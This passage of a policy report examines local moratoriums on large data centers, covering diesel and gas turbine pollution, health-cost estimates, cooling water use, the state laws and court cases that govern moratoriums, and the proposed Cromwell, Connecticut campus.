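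Federal rules let data centers run backup generators without limit in an emergency and for up to 100 hours a year otherwise. Up to 50 of those hours can go to programs in which a grid operator pays the data center to switch to its generators, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Centers’ Use of Diesel Generators for Backup Power Is Commonplace*. A data center may also switch to diesel because of a voltage disturbance that lasts seconds and then stay on it for hours, Latitude Media reports.

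*Air Quality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Assessment of Data Centers in Texas* (2025) estimates that ten 2.5 MW generators, each tested for 100 hours, emit about 12 metric tons of NOx a year. At that rate, the 93 generators in Manassas would emit about 110 metric tons. According to BriefGlance's *Powering the AI Boom*, Virginia's legislative auditors found that data center generators made up less than 4 percent of NOx emissions in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market. The share should be much smaller in a region with one large campus. But a regional share is a poor guide to air quality a few hundred feet downwind on a test day.

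Cleaner engines emit much less NOx. Most installed data center generators meet only an older federal standard, Tier 2, according to a report cited by Compute Law Blog. Tier 2 allows a large generator 6.4 grams of NOx and unburned fuel combined per kilowatt-hour, while the newer Tier 4 standard allows 0.67 grams of NOx. Engines usually meet Tier 4 with selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which injects a urea solution and passes the exhaust over a catalyst that turns NOx into nitrogen and water. The catalyst has to be hot to work well, so it removes less NOx during a short test. Switching to a fuel made from vegetable oil reduces NOx much less, by 8 percent in one manufacturer's study cited by Williams Mullen.

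A town can also limit generator tests to weekday afternoons and forbid running many engines at once. These limits help with the noise and place little burden on the operator.

### Gas turbines that run all year

Some developers install gas turbines because a grid connection can take years. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that planned gas capacity for directly powering US data centers nearly doubled to 189 gigawatts in the first half of 2026. Turbines emit less NOx per unit of electricity than diesel engines, but they run all the time. The table combines the figures from Qiang and colleagues with the Texas estimate, assuming the diesel generators ran at full power.

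| Source of electricity | NOx per megawatt-hour | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Diesel generators, Texas estimate | About 4.8 kg | Tests and outages |
| Southaven turbines without SCR | 0.46 kg | Continuous |
| Regional grid, extra power plants for new demand | 0.18 kg | Continuous |
| Southaven turbines with SCR | 0.04 kg | Continuous |

The Southaven turbines had reached about 1.8 gigawatts by July 2026. Mississippi treated them as mobile equipment, which exempted them from the permits and emission limits that apply to an ordinary power plant. Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines emit about 1,900 metric tons of NOx a year, roughly 17 times as much as all 93 Manassas generators.

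The researchers used satellite readings of nitrogen dioxide, one of the nitrogen oxides, to find out whether this changed the air. They measured the gap between levels within 5 kilometers of the turbines and levels over similar land 10 to 20 kilometers away, then compared that gap in April to July 2026 with the same days and hours in the two previous years. The gap widened by an amount equal to about half the earlier level near the site, the most unusual increase among 656 urban locations in any year since 2020.

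Other explanations fit the evidence poorly. The increase grew as the company added turbines, and it varied with the wind. Two existing power plants nearby would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to cause it. Construction at the site before the turbines arrived had produced no such change.

About 116,000 people live where the increase in nitrogen dioxide was clearest, two-thirds of them across the state line in Tennessee. That area has no official monitor for the gas. The study used satellites, which measure the gas in a column of air rather than at ground level, so it can't show how much any one household breathed. It is still the best direct evidence that a data center's power supply can pollute a whole district.

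Most of this pollution was avoidable. Turbines without SCR produced 78 percent of the electricity and 98 percent of the NOx, and adding SCR to them would prevent about 88 percent of the deaths that the researchers attribute to the site. On a new turbine, the health benefits take 9 to 10 years to cover the cost of SCR, but temporary permission lasts only one or two years. A regulator who weighs costs and benefits over only that period will therefore reject equipment that is worth buying over the turbine's 30-year life.

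Some on-site power emits far less NOx than uncontrolled turbines. The Cromwell listing, for example, mentions fuel cells, which use gas without burning it.

### What the health-cost estimates assume

Qiang and colleagues estimate that the Southaven turbines cause about 4.4 premature deaths a year, which they value at $49 million, or about $11 million per death. This is a statistical estimate, and nobody has identified individual deaths. The researchers estimated the turbines' emissions, modeled where the wind carries the fine particles that form from them, and applied a death rate from long-term studies of US adults.

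Using a death rate from a more recent study nearly doubles the estimate to 8.5 deaths, while using a different air model gives 6.0. The estimate also excludes ozone, childhood asthma and the particles that the turbines emit directly, so the true harm could well be greater. More than 80 percent of the estimated deaths occur outside Mississippi, because the particles take hours to form and travel a long way.

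An estimate of a data center's health cost means little unless readers also know how the same electricity would otherwise be produced. Per megawatt-hour, the turbines' NOx does about 3.6 times as much damage as the NOx from grid power. But when the researchers also counted sulfur dioxide and directly emitted particles, the total damage was about equal, because some of the grid's extra power comes from coal. With SCR, the turbines would do less damage than the grid.

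Other estimates are less detailed. Clean Energy Group (2026), an advocacy organization, cites a study that projected up to 33 premature deaths over five years and up to $99 million a year in health costs from a Virginia data center with gas turbines. The American Lung Association's *SOTA 2026 Data Center Factsheet* (2026) cites modeling that estimates the possible harm in California at $167 million to $266 million a year. That averages about $4 to $7 for each of the state's nearly 40 million residents, though people near power plants and generators would bear more of it.

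Emissions estimates for backup generators depend heavily on how long the generators run. A permit may allow far more hours than an operator uses, so a study based on permitted emissions gives an upper limit on actual emissions. Most emissions linked to data centers come from the power plants that supply them, according to *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026). If a moratorium moves a grid-powered project to the next town, those power plant emissions will hardly change.

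### Cooling with water or with electricity

Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat. A 200 MW site running at 85 percent of its maximum turns about 4.1 million kilowatt-hours of electricity into heat every day. If evaporation removed all of that heat, the site would lose about 1.6 million gallons of water a day. Many sites evaporate water only in warm weather, so their average daily water loss over a year is much lower.

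Developers often promise "closed-loop" cooling, in which the same liquid circulates past the chips repeatedly. Oracle (2026) compares it to a home air conditioner. But the heat must still leave the building. If the loop passes it to dry coolers, which are large radiators with fans, the site needs almost no water for cooling, according to the industry flyer *American Needs Data Centers* (2026). If the loop passes it to a cooling tower, water still evaporates. *FDTD Model of Noise Pollution from an AI Data Center* (2026) describes liquid-cooled sites that work this way. To judge a site's water use, residents need to know how it releases heat on the hottest day of the year.

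Cooling a data center with less water usually takes more electricity. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes a source as saying that evaporative cooling at a technology company's planned campuses in Louisiana would cut electricity demand at the grid's summer peak by 25 to 35 percent compared with dry cooling. Dry coolers also need many fans, which make noise, so a commission that requires dry cooling to protect its wells should ask for a new noise study.

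Water use at power plants also offsets some of the savings. Researchers at Harvard estimated that about three-quarters of the water used to operate 472 large US data centers goes to generating their electricity, according to the Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026). This matters for total water use, but power plants often draw on a different river or aquifer, so it doesn't help a town whose own supply is short.

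### How much water data centers use

The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) says there is no accurate national data on water consumption by data centers. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026) provides the best figures for individual sites, using annual data for 65 data centers around the world, mostly from company reports. The median site withdrew 121,000 gallons a day, about as much as 400 American homes. Withdrawals ranged from 270 gallons to 3.9 million gallons a day.

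Industry representatives often cite the Virginia auditors' 2024 report to say that most data centers use no more water than a large office building. In Cooley and Shimabuku's data, 91 percent of 65 sites used more than the average large office building, which withdraws about 18,000 gallons a day according to a figure from 2012. The results probably differ largely because the 65 sites belong to major technology companies and are likely to be large, whereas Virginia has many ordinary data centers. The 65 sites are therefore the better guide for a hyperscale proposal.

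Data centers also consume a larger share of their water than offices do. The median site evaporated or otherwise consumed 74 percent of the water it withdrew, compared with about 12 percent for public water supplies as a whole. About three-quarters of the water was drinkable. Recycled wastewater can replace some of it if the town has a treatment plant and pipes nearby.

A data center's water use on the hottest day matters more to a water department than its average use. Han and colleagues found that peak daily use is often 6 times the average and sometimes more than 10. At 6 times the average, the median site would need about 730,000 gallons on its peak day, probably when residents are also using the most water. A developer's modest annual total can be accurate even if the site needs new pumps and water mains.

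Whether a data center's water use is a problem depends on the local system's spare capacity. In Newton County, Georgia, a data center's request for 6 million gallons a day could have used up the county's surplus. A developer asked for 1.2 million gallons a day from a Wisconsin town that had less than 2 million to spare, and ended up paying more than $100 million for upgrades. In Indiana, a data center may not run at full capacity until 2031, when its water supply is due to be ready.

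Han and colleagues project that data centers will account for only about 0.6 to 1.1 percent of withdrawals by US public water systems in 2030 if they use water as intensively as in 2024. A data center could still strain the supply of a town with one reservoir, but the Georgia case is little reason for concern in a town with plenty of water and a dry-cooled proposal.

### Which complaints have the strongest evidence

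The evidence of harm is strongest for pollution from gas turbines that run continuously without selective catalytic reduction (SCR), though estimates of the resulting deaths are uncertain. This harm also depends the most on a data center's design. A data center that runs on grid power avoids it, and a permit can require controls that remove most of the pollution.

High water use comes second. Companies' own figures confirm it at some sites, but whether it does harm depends on the cooling system and how much spare water capacity the town has in summer.

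Noise ranks third, mainly because few people have published measurements. Complaints are common and physically plausible, and noise levels vary greatly with distance and equipment. Evidence of annoyance and disturbed sleep is considerably stronger than evidence that data center noise causes any particular disease.

Routine diesel generator testing is the least serious of these concerns. The exhaust is harmful, but the engines run for few hours and add little to regional pollution. Testing is a greater concern where homes are close to a large group of generators, or where the air is already poor, as it is near Contra Costa County's refineries.

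In a place like Bow, where the public knows little about the possible project, nobody can say yet which of these harms would apply. Residents would learn more from the power source, the cooling method and the distance to the nearest home than from the number of megawatts.

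## How a moratorium is adopted and how long it can last

In a place like Bow, a moratorium would give officials time to learn what a developer is planning and to write rules for it. But a local government can adopt one only if state law allows it, and the conditions vary by state. In August 2026 a California judge ordered Imperial County to set aside its data center moratorium because the county had never written down what harm it expected.

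### The Morris draft, clause by clause

In Morris, a small town in western Connecticut, the town planner's draft *Zoning Moratorium on Battery Energy Storage Systems and Data Centers* (Mullen, 2026) proposed a 12-month pause on both kinds of project. The inventory *Connecticut Moratoria* (2026) still listed it as pending in April, with its status unverified.

The town's draft moratorium names the planning and zoning commission as the body that adopts the pause, and cites sections 8-2 and 8-7 of the Connecticut statutes as authority. Section 8-2 is a correct citation because it is the state's general grant of zoning power. Section 8-7 appears to be a mistake, because it deals with appeals to a zoning board. Section 8-3 sets out the procedure for changing zoning rules, including the public hearing, and a court would probably excuse the wrong section number but not a failure to hold that hearing.

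According to its purpose clause, the Morris moratorium is meant to give the town time to evaluate the effects of data centers, to keep any new rules consistent with the town plan, to prevent incompatible uses, and to protect public health and safety in the meantime. The clause does not describe a particular project or harm, which is probably acceptable in Connecticut but would not be enough for an emergency moratorium in California.

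A moratorium's definition of "data center" determines which projects it covers. The draft in Morris defines one as a facility "primarily used for the storage, processing, and distribution of digital data and information". It sets no minimum size but excludes server rooms that only support another business, so an insurance office could still replace its servers. A cryptocurrency mine processes data but hardly stores or distributes any for customers, so its developer could argue that the word "and" in the definition excludes it. Chatham County, North Carolina, addressed this by designating cryptocurrency mining as a separate land use, according to North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026).

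Other places set a threshold. Mattoon's is half an acre of floor space, and it also applies up to 1.5 miles outside the city, where Mattoon controls zoning, according to the City of Mattoon. Seattle's is 20 megavolt-amperes, according to GeekWire. For this kind of equipment, a megavolt-ampere is close to a megawatt (MW). The campus proposed in Delaware City would draw 1,200 MW in 6 million square feet, or 200 watts per square foot. At that density, a building at Mattoon's threshold would draw about 4.4 MW, roughly a fifth of Seattle's threshold. Floor space is easier to check on a drawing, but power is a better measure of a site's demand on the grid and will remain so as chips become denser.

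The central clause of the Morris moratorium forbids officials to "accept, process, hear, or approve" any application to build or expand a data center. It covers zoning permits, special permits, site plans, subdivisions, and zoning changes meant to make room for a data center. If it didn't cover zoning changes, a developer could use the pause to get the land rezoned, as one tried to do in Wallingford before submitting building plans.

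Imperial County's moratorium was weaker. The county still accepted and processed applications and only withheld approval, inewsource (2026) reported. A developer there could have finished most of the review during the pause and been ready for a decision the day it ended. Refusing to accept applications also matters because many states protect applications already filed.

Morris exempts home batteries, small backup systems and any project that already has all its zoning approvals. A project with three of four approvals would have to stop, unless state law protects it. The draft has no procedure for owners to request hardship relief. Adding one would be a small burden and would help the town answer a claim that the pause is unfair to a particular owner.

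Exemptions can also allow more growth than they appear to. Seattle exempted its roughly 30 existing data centers and let each expand by up to 20 megavolt-amperes. If all of them did, they would add about 600 megavolt-amperes, as much as several hyperscale sites. Most probably won't expand that much, but the city's pause limits new buildings much more than it limits new demand. Cleveland's pause covers expansions too, but only for data centers that stand alone as the main use of a property, according to the City of Cleveland's *Cleveland City Council Approves Temporary Pause on New Standalone Data Centers* (2026).

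The Morris pause would last 12 months "unless earlier terminated or extended in accordance with applicable law". During that time the commission must study fire safety, groundwater, noise, traffic, the grid and water for cooling, consider buffers and performance standards, and adopt new zoning rules "as appropriate". This requirement is the most useful part of the draft for a town that expects a lawsuit, because it ties the delay to specific work. But the draft has no deadline for any step, so a commission could do nothing for eleven months and then extend the pause. A due date for the first draft of the new rules would make that harder.

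The draft is also inconsistent about when the pause begins. Under one section it takes effect on adoption, and under another it takes effect once the town has published it in a newspaper and filed it with the clerk. A developer who applied between those two dates would have a good argument that the pause came too late to cover the application. Connecticut requires filing and publication before a zoning change takes effect, so the second version is safer.

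### How long each state allows

Connecticut has no statute limiting how long a zoning moratorium can last. In *Arnold Bernhard & Co. v. Planning and Zoning Commission* (1984), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary moratorium in Westport and ruled that the general zoning statute authorized it. A commission like Cromwell's can therefore adopt a pause by amending its regulations, but the pause has to be reasonable. A six-month pause to write rules for a use that the regulations barely mention should be easy to defend.

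New Hampshire's stricter statute, RSA 674:23, caps a moratorium at one year and allows it only in unusual circumstances that affect a municipality's ability to provide adequate services. The ordinance must describe those circumstances and rest on written findings by the planning board. This could matter in Bow, because a data center's demand for water or fire protection fits the statute well, but noise and higher electricity bills fit it poorly, since neither involves a service the town provides. Bow would do better to begin with the effects on its own services, even if residents care more about something else.

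In Massachusetts, the limits on moratoriums come from court decisions. In *Sturges v. Town of Chilmark* (1980), the state's highest court upheld a limit on the pace of home building on Martha's Vineyard while the town carried out planning studies. In *Zuckerman v. Town of Hadley* (2004), the same court struck down a growth limit that had no end date. These decisions suggest that a moratorium needs an end date and a real study, but both cases were about slowing housing, so they don't settle how long a town may completely halt one industrial use.

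The Colorado Supreme Court upheld a ten-month moratorium in Pitkin County in *Droste v. Board of County Commissioners of Pitkin County* (2007). It rejected the landowners' argument that a state law limited the county's temporary land-use rules to six months, and relied instead on a broader land-use statute that covers cities as well as counties. Aurora's pause is about the same length, and its city charter also gives it powers of its own.

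| State | Source of the power | Who adopts the pause | Time limit | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Government Code section 65858 | City council or county board, by four-fifths | 45 days, or two years with extensions | An immediate threat that approvals would cause |
| New Hampshire | RSA 674:23 | Town meeting or city council | One year | Unusual circumstances affecting local services |
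| Connecticut | General zoning statute, *Arnold Bernhard* | Usually the zoning commission | None fixed | A reasonable temporary measure |
| Massachusetts | General zoning power, *Sturges* and *Zuckerman* | Town meeting or city council | None fixed, but it must end | A planning purpose |
| Colorado | Land-use statutes, *Droste*, city charters | City council or county commissioners | None fixed under the broader statute | A planning purpose |

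### California's emergency procedure

California lets local governments adopt a moratorium very quickly but requires more justification for it. Under Government Code section 65858, which FindLaw reproduces, a council or county board can skip the usual notice and hearing if four-fifths of its members vote for the moratorium. The moratorium expires after 45 days.

The board can then extend the moratorium twice, first for 10 months and 15 days and then for a year. Each extension needs notice, a public hearing and another four-fifths vote. A board that gives notice and holds a hearing before the first vote can instead adopt one extension of 22 months and 15 days. Either way, the maximum is two years. Ten days before the moratorium or an extension expires, the board must publish a report on what it has done about the problem that prompted the moratorium.

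This explains why so many California pauses begin at 45 days, including Pittsburg's and San Diego's, the latter reported in KESQ's *San Diego City Council unanimously passes moratorium on data centers* (2026). The short period is little indication of how long a council expects to need. Palm Springs also started with 45 days and can extend its pause to two years, according to KVCR's *Coachella becomes second California city to ban data centers* (2026), and Monterey Park extended a 45-day pause to January 2027, LAist reported. Pittsburg's pause will expire around December 10 unless the council extends it.

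The ordinance must include findings that can be difficult to make. They must show that there is a "current and immediate threat" to the public's health, safety or welfare, and that granting more permits would cause that threat. The California Attorney General (2023) has advised that an emergency zoning ordinance without these findings is invalid.

Imperial County's moratorium failed on this point. The county's zoning already allowed data centers without a discretionary vote, and several applications were pending when the supervisors adopted a 45-day pause in June 2026. They extended it in July (Imperial County, 2026). A company proposing a data center of nearly one million square feet sued. At a hearing, Sebastian Rucci, the company's lawyer and developer, called the pause a "manufactured emergency" driven by public pressure, according to Trellis' *California Judge Skeptical of County's Data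 Center Freeze*.

In the Imperial County Superior Court's *Tentative Decision* (2026), Judge Jeffrey Jones agreed with the company about the findings. The statute requires a threat as well as a conflict with future rules. Jones explained that the June ordinance showed only that new data centers might conflict with rules the county was still considering. The July extension was stronger because it stated that permits were imminent, but it still referred only to "concerns regarding adverse effects" and "potential harms" without naming any.

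Jones relied partly on a 2019 appeals court decision about Huntington Park, a small city near Los Angeles that had stopped new charter schools after receiving inquiries about them. A headline from the land-use law firm Abbott & Kindermann (2019) summarized the lesson as mere inquiries not being enough to justify a moratorium. Sutter County had won an older case because it described development agreements that were close to taking effect and could have changed the county's character before voters had a chance to act.

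Imperial County could probably have avoided this defeat by adding a few specific paragraphs to its ordinance. Jones wrote that if the ordinance had stated facts showing a threat, the court would not have reweighed them or decided whether they were true. A county that expected gas turbines could have cited the nitrogen dioxide that Qiang and colleagues measured around Southaven. A county with little spare water could have stated the shortfall it expected on a hot day. The test is lenient, but a county has to gather its evidence before it votes.

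Despite the ruling, the data center still needs an environmental review, and Jones refused to order the county to process the company's applications in a particular way. *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze* (Dodd, 2026) reports that the county began writing a new moratorium. The county may face another obstacle, because section 65858 allows a second moratorium after the first has ended only if it responds to different circumstances. The county could argue that a moratorium set aside by a court doesn't count as the first, but the statute doesn't address that situation.

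It isn't clear whether San José used section 65858. Focal News' *San Jose Moves to Halt New Data Centers* (2026) reported that the sponsors wanted an "urgency ordinance", which would be consistent with that section. KQED described the same proposal as effectively a pledge to consider no projects until the new standards passed. After the vote, Menconi called the result a temporary ban, which could describe either. If the council used section 65858, it needed nine of its eleven votes, and the pause will expire on January 1, 2027, unless the council extends it. A pledge would have no such deadline, but it would leave the zoning rules unchanged, so it would hold only for decisions that the council controls.

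### When a delay becomes a taking

The US Constitution requires governments to pay for private property they take for public use. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a rule normally counts as a taking, even if the owner keeps the land, when it removes all economically beneficial use of the property. A moratorium on all building seems to remove all such use while it lasts.

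The Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The agency had halted most building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan to protect the lake. Landowners argued that the agency automatically owed them money because they had lost every use of their land during that time. The Court held that judges must consider the whole property, including its future use, because land keeps much of its value when the owner can expect to build on it later. The majority also worried that requiring payment for every delay would lead officials to abandon planning or rush it.

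This left landowners with the case-by-case test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). Courts consider how much the rule costs the owner, how much it interferes with the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and what kind of government action it is. A rule that applies to everyone is easier to defend than one that singles out an owner or lets the government occupy the land.

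Data center developers have a weaker takings claim than the Tahoe landowners, because a data center moratorium usually leaves other uses open. The owner can still build a warehouse, farm the land or sell it. The developer in Hill County, Texas, for example, had contracts to buy more than 800 acres for over $80 million. If it had borrowed $80 million at 8 percent to buy the land, a one-year pause would have cost it $6.4 million in interest, or 8 percent of the price. Courts seldom find a taking when an owner loses such a small share of a property's value.

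Developers can answer that interest is the least of their losses. The Hill County company argued that the pause threatened its place in a planning process run by ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, and that missing that process could delay the project by a year or more, according to Texas Public Radio's *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026). A six-month pause can delay a project by much more than six months if the project loses its place in line for power. This is a good argument about economic harm, but it is weaker on the developer's expectations, since a developer that buys land before it has approvals knows that a town may change its rules.

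The length of a moratorium still matters. The majority in *Tahoe-Sierra* suggested that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism", though it accepted the trial judge's finding that 32 months was reasonable in that case. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, in dissent, counted nearly six years during which the owners could not build, because he included the restrictions that followed the moratoriums. Cromwell's six-month moratorium and Aurora's ten-month one are under a year. A California moratorium lasting a full two years would be over it, and a council that wanted that long should be able to show steady progress on its rules.

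### The lawsuits of 2026

Developers sued at least six local governments over data center moratoriums in 2026. They did best when they relied on state law.

| Place | The pause | Main claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill County, Texas | Adopted May 12 | The county had no such power | County repealed it; developer dropped the suit for $100,000 in legal fees |
| Imperial County, California | 45 days from June, then extended | No finding of an immediate threat | Judge ordered the county to set it aside |
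| Chatham County, North Carolina | One year from February | Vested rights and the state's law on moratoriums | Judge exempted the developer |
| Nashville, Tennessee | July 21 to December 1 | The city targeted one company | Judge largely dismissed the suit |
| Eagan, Minnesota | One year from February | The city had no such power | Suit filed June 15 |
| Gibraltar, Michigan | One year from March 9 | The city meant to defeat a filed application | Suit reported in August |

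Hill County had the weakest legal position. Texas cities have zoning authority, but counties typically can't block development (The Texas Tribune, 2026). The county's commissioners still voted three to two to bar the start of data center construction. The developer, RCM Hill, planned a 1,235 MW campus there, according to its *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026). The company alleged that the commissioners' chair had called the proposed moratorium "illegal" at the meeting where they adopted it.

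RCM Hill asked for $100 million in damages, and the commissioners repealed the moratorium in early June. The company later dropped the case in exchange for the legal fees, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) argues that the repeal appears to confirm that Texas counties lack this power. That is probably right, but the repeal is weak evidence for it, because a rural county facing a $100 million claim might give up even with a decent defense.

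In Chatham County, the developer ECO TIP West had spent more than $11 million on a planned 750 MW site. The company said it had relied on a county permit confirming that the zoning allowed the project, and it argued that the county had broken North Carolina's statute on moratoriums (Dixon, 2026, *Developer Fights NC County's Data Center Moratorium*). A state judge ruled for the developer (Law360, *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*). The county still has a moratorium, but it doesn't cover the best-known project it was likely to stop.

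Nashville had more success defending its moratorium in court. DC BLOX, which wanted to build a data center next to the city's zoo, sued and called the moratorium a "targeted attack", according to Nashville Scene. The company argued that the city had violated its right to equal protection by acting hastily once the plan became public. It also pointed out that the city's zoning administrator had found a data center acceptable under the earlier zoning, according to Axios' *DC Blox sues over Metro's data center moratorium* (2026). A federal court largely dismissed the suit, according to Akers' *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*. Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*, which appears to cover the same case, reports that the developer had been inconsistent about what property interest it was claiming. The judge dismissed that suit without prejudice,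 so the developer can refile.

Companies have sued Eagan, Minnesota, and Gibraltar, Michigan, over their data center moratoriums, making similar claims. Eagan Capital, a data center owner, argues that Eagan had no authority to suspend development and is seeking $50,000 (MPR News, *Lawsuit filed against city of Eagan over one-year data center moratorium*, 2026). In Gibraltar, the developer Raeden applied in February to build a 100 MW data center on a former steel site, and the city adopted its moratorium a few weeks later. Raeden argues that the moratorium's timing and text show the city meant to stop its application (Oladimeji, *Raeden Says Michigan Moratorium Unlawfully Halted Gibraltar Data Center Project*, 2026).

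Government attorneys' objections have stopped some moratoriums before they reached a judge. In Logan County, Illinois, the state's attorney declared a 12-month pause invalid, and a $5 billion data center could again come to a vote (Olsen, 2026, *Data center moratorium declared invalid*). Commissioners in Forsyth County, North Carolina, rejected a pause after their attorney warned of legal challenges (Laissle, 2026, *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*). Such warnings may stop more pauses than lawsuits do, since few small governments want to pay for a test case.

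The developers' best argument is that a local government has only the powers its state gives it, so a moratorium that skips the state's conditions is void. This argument doesn't rely on the Constitution, and a judge can often decide it by comparing the ordinance with the statute. Where the state's conditions are loose, as in Connecticut, towns can persuasively reply that if officials had to finish new rules before pausing projects, developers would rush to file under the old ones, and the new rules would come too late to affect those projects. Where the conditions are strict, a town's only real defense is to meet them before the vote.

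Towns have a stronger defense against the claim that they targeted one company. Nearly every moratorium follows a proposal, because that is usually how a town discovers that its zoning has no rules for data centers. That timing alone shouldn't make a moratorium unlawful if it applies to every developer and the town does write the rules. The defense is much weaker if the moratorium's definition fits only one project, or if officials have publicly said they want to stop that project. The judge in Imperial County didn't decide this question, so a clearer answer may come from Gibraltar.

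None of these rulings binds courts in other states, and a California trial court's decision doesn't bind courts even in other California counties. The Imperial County decision poses little risk to Cromwell and Aurora, because neither acted under section 65858. It matters more to Pittsburg, since any extension of its 45-day pause will need findings that a judge could compare with the ones Jones rejected.

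## Cromwell and the Connecticut towns that acted early

Cromwell's six-month pause is fairly safe legally, but it may only delay the project. The developer says the town's zoning already allows a data center on its site. Unless the commission changes the rules by about early June 2027, the same project can come back under the current ones.

### The Geer Street project

Cromwell has about 14,000 residents and lies on the Connecticut River south of Hartford. Global Common, a developer of power plants and other energy projects based in Garden City, New York, wants to build a data center campus on industrial land off Geer Street. This is very probably the project that residents protested in December. Global Common is behind the LoopNet listing, and a 300 MW campus would easily be the largest in Connecticut.

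Global Common's *Connecticut Data Center Project* describes a 159-acre site, larger than the 130 acres in the listing. The company has an exclusive option to buy two parcels. It plans to start with about 40 MW of computing and expand to 300 MW or more. At 85 percent of 300 MW, the campus would use as much electricity as about 200,000 average American homes.

Global Common gives no floor area. At the Delaware City proposal's density of 200 watts per square foot, 300 MW would need about 1.5 million square feet (34 acres) of floor. That seems plausible, since the company expects to build on about a third of the site (53 acres), and the fuel cells need room too.

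Pennello's statement that the project is at least 60 times bigger than any data center now operating in the state most likely refers to power. Dividing 300 MW by 60 gives 5 MW, a believable size for the largest data center in a state that has few. The same calculation for the project's 1.5 million square feet gives only 25,000 square feet, which would be surprisingly small for the state's largest, given that the drug company Pfizer has about 12,000 square feet in Groton just for its own computing.

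The developer had posted the plans on its website by late September 2026. By then, according to Global Common, the town had written a letter confirming that the zoning permits a data center "by right", meaning the owner needs no special permission for that use. A developer can request such a letter without public notice. In November the school board discussed the data center's possible effects and parents' concerns, NBC Connecticut reported.

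Hundreds of residents publicly opposed the project around the time of the planning and zoning commission's hearing on December 3. One listed their concerns to Connecticut Public, the state's public broadcaster, as "the noise, the air, water, electricity". The commission then adopted the pause. The LoopNet listing had advertised "strong municipal support already secured" to prospective tenants, but the town now seems less supportive than that suggests.

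### The case for the project

At least one speaker at the hearing supported the data center. Global Common argues for the project by citing its power supply and the sand-and-gravel business it would replace. That business now sends trucks along a residential part of Geer Street, and the project would end that traffic. The company also promises to preserve open space along the street, and both changes would benefit the nearest neighbors.

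The open space would help less with noise. If the buildings and equipment filled a 53-acre square in the middle of a square site, they would come within about 550 feet of the property line. A cooling unit that measures 70 dB at 50 feet would produce about 49 dB at that distance, and two together would exceed the 51 dB night limit. The real layout will differ, but the company would still need quiet equipment or barriers.

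The fuel cells address a more serious objection, which is pollution. They turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction and emit very little of the pollution that made the Southaven turbines harmful, though they still emit carbon dioxide. Global Common expects to use grid power only for offices and auxiliary equipment, so Connecticut's utilities should have little to build for the site. The campus would still compete with New England's power plants for pipeline gas, which can run short in cold weather, and that competition could raise electricity prices across the region.

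Electricity customers might also help pay for the campus in a less obvious way. Connecticut counts fuel cells as a renewable source even when they run on natural gas, so they earn credits that electricity suppliers buy to meet the state's renewable energy targets. Global Common cites credit prices of about $34 per megawatt-hour. At full size the campus would generate about 2.2 million megawatt-hours a year, so:

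2.2 million × $34 ≈ $76 million a year

Suppliers pass the cost of these credits on to their customers, so the project could affect residents' bills through the credits as well as the grid. Such a large supply of credits would probably push their price down, and the campus may never reach 300 MW, so $76 million is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

Tax revenue is the other argument for the project, and the best guide to it is Waterford's agreement with NE Edge. That agreement was worth $231 million over 30 years, according to The Commercial Record's *Lawmakers bet on data centers gets traction* (2023). The Waterford plan was for about 1.5 million square feet, close to the estimate for Cromwell. Spread evenly, the payments would be $7.7 million a year, or about $540 per resident in Cromwell. A building trades council also predicted 1 million hours of union labor in Waterford, roughly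 500 people working full time for a year. Waterford never collected the money because the Siting Council's 2024 decision halted the plan. Cromwell would have to negotiate its own terms, but a town of 14,000 should seriously consider an offer of that size.

### What the town has to do by June

The pause may delay the project by only a few months, because Global Common had not filed a site plan and expected to do so in early 2027. The company counts its construction schedule from the day it pays a deposit on equipment. The table shows that schedule for a deposit paid in January 2027 and for one paid in June, after the pause.

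| Phase | Time from deposit | Deposit in January 2027 | Deposit in June 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 40 MW | 18–21 months | July to October 2028 | December 2028 to March 2029 |
| Full 300 MW | 26–32 months | March to September 2029 | August 2029 to February 2030 |

The listing's target of opening in the second quarter of 2028 was already doubtful, since even a January deposit would miss it.

The pause has a much greater effect on which rules will apply. Section 8-2h of the Connecticut statutes protects an application from later zoning changes if it meets the rules in force on the day the developer files it. If Global Common had filed a complete site plan before the commission acted, Cromwell might have had to review a 300 MW campus under rules that permit it by right, and the commission could not then have refused the project for being a data center. By acting in December, the commission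 kept its freedom to change the rules, though it had little time left.

A moratorium doesn't change the underlying zoning, so if it expires before the commission adopts a new rule, the by-right permission returns. The commission has to advertise a hearing, hold it, vote, and publish the new rule before the rule takes effect. To finish by early June, it probably needs a draft by the end of March and a hearing by early May. It could extend the moratorium, since Connecticut sets no fixed limit, but a court would be more likely to uphold an extension if the commission had a draft to show.

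The most important change would be to require a special permit for large data centers. That would guarantee a public hearing and let the commission attach conditions. The new rules should also specify which noise class applies, and the town could measure background noise around Geer Street over the winter.

Global Common intends to build in phases, so the commission should review the full 300 MW from the start. Otherwise it could approve a 40 MW building and later find it hard to refuse the rest. The company is also open to selling the land with its power supply or bringing in a partner, so another company might build the campus. A promise to use fuel cells would do little to protect the neighbors unless it is a condition that binds later owners.

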